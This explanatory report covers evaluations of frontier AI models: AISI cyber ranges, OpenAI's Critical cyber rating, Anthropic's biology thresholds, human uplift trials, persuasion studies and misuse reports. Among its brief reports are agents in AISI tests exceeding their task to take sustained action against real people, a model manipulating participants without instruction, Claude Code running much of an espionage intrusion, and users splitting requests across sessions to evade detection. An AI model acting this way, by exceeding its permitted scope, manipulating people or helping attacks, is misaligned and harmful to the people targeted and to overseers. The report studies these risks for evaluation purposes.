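Developers run many tests on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the safeguards against harmful requests, because refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, refusals tended to lower scores in red teaming, uplift trials and some automated biology tests, so Anthropic took several of its published scores from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though Anthropic believes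 this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

Test results also depend on the tester's effort. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI explains that it limits models to 2.5 million tokens (units of text, often shorter than a word) on each of its short cyber tasks so that it can compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million in its simulated networks, and expects that a larger budget would improve the results. A success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a failure may only mean that the tester gave it too little time or poor tools. This is one reason developers so often conclude that they cannot rule an ability out.

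### Breaking into a simulated network

AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

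These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intruder may have to combine dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for a model to attack. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and has to do the rest alone. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. Zero Energy, which AISI first used in late 2026, is much harder than The Last Ones.

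| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
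| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. In April it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

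Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and one that finishes 6 of 10 could have a rate from about 26% to 88%. The results on The Last Ones alone therefore do not establish that the newer version of Mythos Preview was better, although its success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case. Even a 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker. At that rate, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one success, unless someone notices the failures and shuts the attacker out.

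The Last Ones range has no active defenders, and models face no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes one that has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route for the attacker. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. To succeed, a model must obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can reuse. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps,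 and that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the target.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of about $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run, which press reports emphasised, took only about five hours. The consistency is more impressive than the speed, since 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under these conditions.

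Some of those conditions made the task easier. A configuration error let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also smaller than a real company's, with no cloud services, real users or security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

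AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for what the Astra models can do once inside a network like this one, particularly as AISI cut off their internet access. It does not apply to getting into the network, which the test did not measure. AISI plans to test the models starting both inside and outside the network in its next version, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

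Even a perfect result on a range does not show that a criminal could use the model to cause harm. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a criminal using the public version would have to get past. He would also need initial access to a victim's network and would have to avoid or outpace its defenders. The ranges therefore measure only one part of an attacker's chance of success. Expected harm also depends on how many people try and how much damage each successful attack does, which the ranges don't measure.

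More realistic tests carry their own risks. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond the task AISI had set and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, having tightened internet access and added live monitoring, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

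### OpenAI's route from High to Critical

Scores on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Particle News' *OpenAI flags rising cyber risk in next models*. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes three kinds of evidence for this decision. One was ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination: material from the test may have been in the model's training data. If so, the score could partly reflect memorization.

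OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra ran code of its choice on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text. It also found two zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not yet know about, and used them in an attack. This is stronger evidence than the perfect score because a model cannot have memorised an undiscovered flaw.

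The remaining evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

These results match much of OpenAI's definition of Critical, but not clearly all of it. One way to meet the definition is to exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems without human help. Besides the V8 flaws, *Path to Astra* describes success against one browser and one operating system, but it does not state how much guidance the experts gave. OpenAI also does not say whether Astra qualified this way or by meeting the alternative condition, which concerns new attack strategies. The designation was therefore a judgement based on several strong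 results.

A Critical rating obliged OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards and contributed to delays, so the company is unlikely to have applied it carelessly. But the rating also advertises a powerful product, which makes tests by people outside the company useful. There are now two substantial sets of these tests.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of challenges, FrontierCyber, requires models to find zero-days in real software and hardware.

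| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty level except Elite, where neither model solved any challenges. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. In a separate test of complete attacks, including planning and recovery from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

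AISI's Zero Energy results also support OpenAI's conclusion. The Romanian outlet cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that the models' research behaviour there was consistent with the Critical rating for both Astra models. AISI and Irregular confirmed that Astra is much better at hacking than the model before it and can carry out long attacks without help. They used different tasks from OpenAI, so they did not confirm each of the attacks OpenAI describes.

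### Biology and the use of precaution

Developers test a model's ability to help with parts of making a biological weapon, such as knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, because it would be irresponsible to make one to see whether the model's instructions worked. They ask experts whether help with these parts would together amount to serious help. Anthropic used three automated tests to assess Mythos 5.1 against CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. For each test, it decided what score it would consider notable.

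| Test | What it measures | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Planning a complex, multi-step process for acquiring a pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Answering virology questions that include images | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| DNA screening test | Designing DNA that would pass a supplier's checks and still serve its purpose | All 5 criteria for all 10 pathogens | All 5 criteria for 1 of 10 |

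The model scored more than twice the expert average on the image questions, but small differences between models mean little. When Anthropic updated that test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test. Its automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not, so Anthropic doubts that the results reliably indicate whether a design would be biologically viable.

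Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 "may cross" CB-1, and that it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model does. In the summary of the same document, the company judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic applies the same safeguards whether or not the model crosses CB-1.

Developers adopted this precaution in 2025, when their tests had become good enough to cause concern but could not settle the question. According to an abstract of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company assessed Claude Opus 4 with trials with people, expert red teaming and several automated biology tests, and still could not rule out the level of help that requires ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI took precautions with ChatGPT agent for the same reason. A model's failure on a test proves little, so developers who waited for certainty would not act until long after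 the ability had appeared.

The precaution inconveniences some legitimate users, and it also gives a developer less reason to find out whether the safeguards are needed. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place. It treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities in July 2026 and later did the same with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These labels are better evidence of which protections Anthropic applied than of how much each model could help a novice.

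### Why Anthropic says its models fall short of CB-2

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, because the model cannot functionally replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need.

The main evidence is expert red teaming. Specialists worked with a helpful-only version of the model on catastrophic scenarios and rated its assistance from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The experts rated the resulting scenarios as largely feasible, so the case against CB-2 depends on how much the model contributed to them.

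Anthropic also reports that the model rarely came up with new ideas and tended to return to the same design however the tester phrased the request. It presented some guessed quantities as facts, and some of its scaling errors were as large as a factor of ten. It readily revised its over-optimistic plans when a user challenged them, but users who did not know enough to object carried the errors forward. Anthropic's science fellows, who took part for the first time, produced plans that reviewers found only marginally feasible because of significant gaps in the protocols and operational details.

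A more worrying result comes from a defensive exercise. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

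Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, though specialists still noticed technical problems that the model missed. This is close to the substitution for expertise that CB-2 describes. But five teams are a very small sample, and they only wrote a plan, while CB-2 covers the whole process through to dissemination. The exercise is good evidence that a model can replace some expertise, but much weaker evidence that it can replace as much as CB-2 requires.

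Anthropic's confidence has also varied. In its June 2026 system card, *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That finding might have been enough to cross the threshold under the earlier wording of CB-2 that ConductAtlas recorded, but it is not enough under the current wording. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, so here too its precautions did not depend entirely on the threshold.

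Outsiders have checked much less of this than they have in cybersecurity. *Review of the CB risk determination*, published on the forum LessWrong, examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and agrees that the model is unlikely to cross CB-2. Its main criticism is that the decision depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemistry. The small number matters because those three experts' ratings ranged from 0 to the level of a specialist.

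The reviewers also argue that Anthropic may have underestimated the model in one automated test of predicting and designing RNA sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had already given the task to 57 skilled people, who could spend two to three hours on it. Anthropic allowed the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model, measured by cost. They recommend giving the model a larger budget or publishing how its score changes with the budget. Either would show whether the model had reached its limit or merely run out of tokens.

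Outside specialists helped build Anthropic's tests and took part in its red teaming, but that is different from checking the company's conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic gave outside testers a near-final version of the model to test for other risks, such as autonomy, but has disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk. The reviewers want an outside assessor to see all the non-public evidence and question the company about it, as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio did for a recent Anthropic risk report.

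## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Tests of a model on its own leave out the person who would misuse it. A model can outscore expert virologists while its user asks the wrong question, believes a wrong answer or contaminates the cell cultures. The user might also have done just as well with a search engine. A controlled trial addresses both problems by comparing people who have the AI system with people who have only their ordinary tools. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, differences in talent and effort should roughly cancel out, and the remaining difference in results is an estimate of uplift, the added help from AI.

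Researchers running these trials need an outcome they can measure without causing harm, and enough participants who reach it. Persuasion trials easily meet both conditions. Biology trials are more difficult because researchers have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and very few novices complete them.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and half of the group came from biological fields. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so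 the trial measured how much the models could help a novice but did not test the safeguards.

The tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. After a pipetting exercise, participants could try to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted each one.

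In the AI group, 5.2% of participants (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates practically equal, and two more would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by about two and a half.

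Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer participants finished, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (nine or ten successes in the AI group rather than five) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 13 successes).

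The partial results are more informative because more people contributed to them. In the AI group, 53 people grew cells successfully, compared with 42 in the internet group, and AI users did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. When the team divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

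The team also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%. This is the best single summary of the trial, but it deserves less confidence than a preregistered result because the team chose the analysis after the trial.

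Records of participants' work suggest why AI helped so little. Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for DNA assembly they often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. AI users asked for materials sooner, but were right about as often as the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. By the end, AI users considered the models less helpful than they had in the second week, while people without AI had become more convinced that it would have helped them.

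Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could make a virus unaided, because the team supplied a working laboratory and the reagents, simplified the DNA assembly and let participants treat each task separately. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and join the steps together. AI might help with some of that too, but the trial did not measure it.

### Biology at a computer

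A second trial, using models of the same generation, produced a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

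| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| A coding task on DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | No score |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | No score |

The one test without a gain was Long-Form Virology, in which the researchers gave every participant the published paper the problem was based on. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the advantage of using AI, since participants no longer had to find the right source. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this explanation remains a guess.

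The most important reason for the gap between the two trials is probably that they measured different kinds of outcome. A written test requires only correct answers, and a novice can often get one by passing the question to a model. The models alone often outscored the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 0.492 and AI-assisted novices scored 0.253. In the laboratory, participants must also carry out the procedure several times without spoiling it, and Hong and colleagues required success at three such tasks together.

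The participants differed as well. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, so most of the test results come from a very small group. Some participants in the study had experience evaluating models or writing prompts, which could have made them better than most novices at getting help from AI. These differences affect the size of the gain but probably don't explain all of it, because novices with AI did better on seven of the eight tests.

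Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of AI users gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That is worrying, although some of them may not have asked for anything the safeguards should block.

### Developers' own trials

Developers mostly test whether AI helps people write a better plan. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It appears to omit a text-based study that OpenAI published in 2024, which Hong and colleagues cite.

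In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting plans for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric, which is better than having the developer mark them. But in a group of eight, one unusually able person can noticeably move the average. A convincing plan may also still fail in the laboratory.

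Anthropic ran two further trials for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the model's system card, the company now uses participants who have PhDs in biology but no weapons expertise. The trials therefore measure help to trained biologists rather than novices, which is more relevant to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

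*Section 2*, from the same outside summary, reports that virology protocols contained an average of 4.3 critical failures when people used Mythos Preview, the newest model, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Because users of Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than users of its successor, a difference of one failure may reflect who took part more than which model they used. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the trial on catastrophic scenarios, the graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and could credibly be carried out.

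Trials of this size can detect little other than a very large effect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic run larger evaluations with people. This is probably more urgent than the outside assessment it also recommends, because an independent assessor would find it just as hard to draw conclusions from ten participants.

### Two readings of the laboratory result

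One reading of the laboratory trial is that the danger from chatbots is overstated. Zhang and colleagues note that by the time of the trial, a leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting. If novices with such models still could not do noticeably better at the core sequence, then their lack of manual skill holds them back, and a model that knows even more biology may not help much.

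The other reading is that the models were already old. Model development had continued for months by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and at least one of the main obstacles was a fault in the models. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Novices may also become better at using AI. The participants had only four hours of training with it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

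Both readings overstate the trial's evidence of no effect. The trial is strong evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn most novices into competent virologists. But its interval includes a doubling of a novice's chances, which is the uplift the earlier worked example assumed for biological attacks.

The second reading is plausible, but higher test scores are weak evidence for it. Models already scored high in 2025 without a corresponding improvement in participants' laboratory results. A model that reliably avoided the specific errors that held participants back would be better evidence.

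A new trial could decide between the readings by giving the same physical tasks to three groups: one with the internet alone, one with the mid-2025 models and one with current models. If the group with current models clearly beat the group with the older ones, the age of the models would have mattered. If both AI groups matched the internet group, with an interval narrow enough to exclude even a doubling, the first reading would be right, at least for chatbots and novices.

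Detecting a doubling in the success rate would take a much larger trial or tasks that are easier to finish. At a base rate of 6.6%, a standard calculation gives about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. With three groups, that is nearly five times as many people as Hong and colleagues recruited. If a longer trial raised the base rate to 20%, around 65 people per group would be enough. Giving novices more time is therefore probably a better use of money than recruiting more of them. It is also more realistic, because a determined attacker would not stop after eight weeks.

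### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion directly, and almost every participant provides a result. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at AISI, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the main experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

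| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion, in points | Further change achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This coaching raised their effect by about one point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

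The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with it as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a partner's claims were false. These are correlations, but they suggest that a propagandist could let a model make false claims without making it much less persuasive.

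In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Among participants who had talked about the charity, those who had talked to the AI were no more generous with a new bonus. This is reassuring about single conversations meant to change someone's politics, though repeated conversations might work better. It is less reassuring about fraud, because the victim only has to stay persuaded until the money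 is sent.

The comparison also differs from the biology trials because it is between AI and human persuaders, so it does not measure how much better a manipulator becomes with an AI assistant. It still shows that someone running a text-based campaign could replace skilled staff with a model, which affects the number of attempts as much as their success. Finding people to persuade could still be difficult. Participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes, and few strangers online would give a campaign that much attention.

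Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, studied influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by creating false urgency. Their nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards that favoured one side of a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. Others talked to a model that had a hidden goal of persuading them and, in some cases, instructions to use manipulative techniques.

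With those instructions, 30.3% of the model's replies on public policy contained a manipulative technique. Without them, 8.8% did, even though the model had been told not to deceive anyone. The extra manipulation often made no detectable difference to the outcome. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more.

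Counting manipulative phrases in tests would therefore be a poor way to measure how much a model influences people. A safeguard that looked only for such phrases could miss a persuasive model that rarely uses them.

The subject made a large difference too. The model was most effective on investment and least on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views. This may be partly because the health cards imitated reviews from ordinary users and were unusually convincing. Results in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures, so a developer that tests only in English-speaking Western countries could misjudge the risk elsewhere.

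Google DeepMind (2026) connects this research to the exploratory threshold for manipulation in Google's framework. The experiments are a serious attempt at the test such a threshold requires, but Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real losses, so their participants risked only small bonuses on fictitious funds, supplements and charities. The studies also did not test the use of a model to write material for a human manipulator, although many ordinary fraudsters would use one this way.

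### Hacking

There is less evidence on how much AI helps people in cybersecurity. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour hacking contest on a university campus with 17 new challenges. Every participant received an AI assistant, so the contest could show how people used it but not how much they gained from it. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who tried to approach benchmarks from a national competition using an AI framework. His case can suggest where AI helps a beginner, but it cannot show what he would have achieved without it.

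A proper trial would be easier to run than the one in biology, because it wouldn't need a laboratory and the attack could be realistic. Researchers could give novices access to a simulated network such as AISI's, let half of them use AI, and count the steps each person completed.

The contest's organisers also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help, a comparison that such a trial should keep. If agents alone do as well as novices working with them, the novice's skill no longer limits the attack. Tests of the model would then be a better guide to the danger than trials with people, since the attacker would need little more than a target and access to the model.

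## Misuse observed on deployed systems

Capability tests and trials show what people could do with a model, and developers can find out what people actually try by looking at their own users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic search for accounts that break their rules, ban them, and publish reports on some of them. These reports are the best public evidence that criminals and governments already use AI for hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud. They are much weaker evidence of how common each misuse is, because the companies choose which cases to publish and outsiders cannot read the conversations. Most of the evidence on sexual imagery and violence by individuals comes from charities, police and journalists.

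### How developers find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: automated detection tools, the company's enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public information. Investigators then review the activity, work out who is behind it if they can, and ban the accounts. They also use their findings to improve safeguards and share them with governments and other companies.

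The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, began in several of these ways. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus spread more easily. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. In another, a tip from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI exposed a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

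Outsiders sometimes find misuse before developers do. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Gambit Security found Russian-speaking criminals using the coding assistant Cursor to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other firms.

An AI developer sees a different part of an operation than a social network or a victim does. It may see propaganda while someone is still drafting it, but it has to rely on others to learn who read it. Some requests also look harmless on their own. A group in Yemen developing guided weapons split its work across many sessions so that no single one revealed the purpose. Anthropic does not keep customers' content under some of the services that businesses use, and the virology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests.

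A ban may not keep a user out for long either. The operator of that platform returned within days, and within weeks was using new identities to continue developing it.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Most threat reports describe a handful of striking cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) instead studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

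| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Attackers mostly used Claude to prepare for attacks. Only 54 of them used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Many of the attackers may never have got into a network, and some who did may have gone back to their usual tools, so the low number does not show that the models were bad at this.

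These percentages cover only the accounts that Guru and colleagues had enough detail to classify, not every account Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year. Someone who asked for one piece of malware and left is less likely to be in the sample than someone who worked with Claude for weeks.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The usual formula for expected harm instead multiplies its factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero.

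They chose to add the component scores rather than multiply them so that incomplete evidence would still count. Suppose, with invented weights, that each component is worth up to 33 points. A user who clearly means harm and has built working malware with Claude might get 30 points for each of the first two components and none for impact, because nobody has found a victim. Adding gives 60, while multiplying would give zero, which wouldn't help an investigator who wants to stop the attack before there is a victim.

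Guru and colleagues present the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, not as a prediction of whether an attack will succeed. Its drawback is that it does not measure harm. An account that scores 80 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40, and adding up the scores would not give an estimate of the year's damage.

The finding that attracted most attention was that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. With this many accounts, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. Attackers may have started doing riskier things, or Anthropic may have become better at noticing them. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

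Better detection could in principle account for the whole rise. The published figures would be the same if 56 of every 100 attackers did medium-risk work throughout the year, but investigators found evidence for only 33 of them at first and for all 56 after their tools improved.

There is some evidence of a real shift. Between the two halves of the year, the use of Claude for looking up accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9% and for automated data theft by 6.2%, while its use for developing attack tools fell by 12%. This suggests that more attackers were using the model after breaking in. But these numbers also depend on what investigators noticed, and the changes are small compared with the jump in scores. Anthropic could largely settle whether the shift is real by applying its current detection tools to a random sample of older accounts, if it still has the records.

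The problem will affect future comparisons too. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect behaviour associated with high scores, so it should catch more high-scoring accounts next year even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

### Three cases

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a suspected state-sponsored group whose espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum risk score of 100. It used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, so counting techniques would not have revealed how dangerous it was. The group stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security testing tools and let the agent run much of the attack. Claude Code explored networks, broke in, moved between machines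 and took data, and it made many of the decisions itself.

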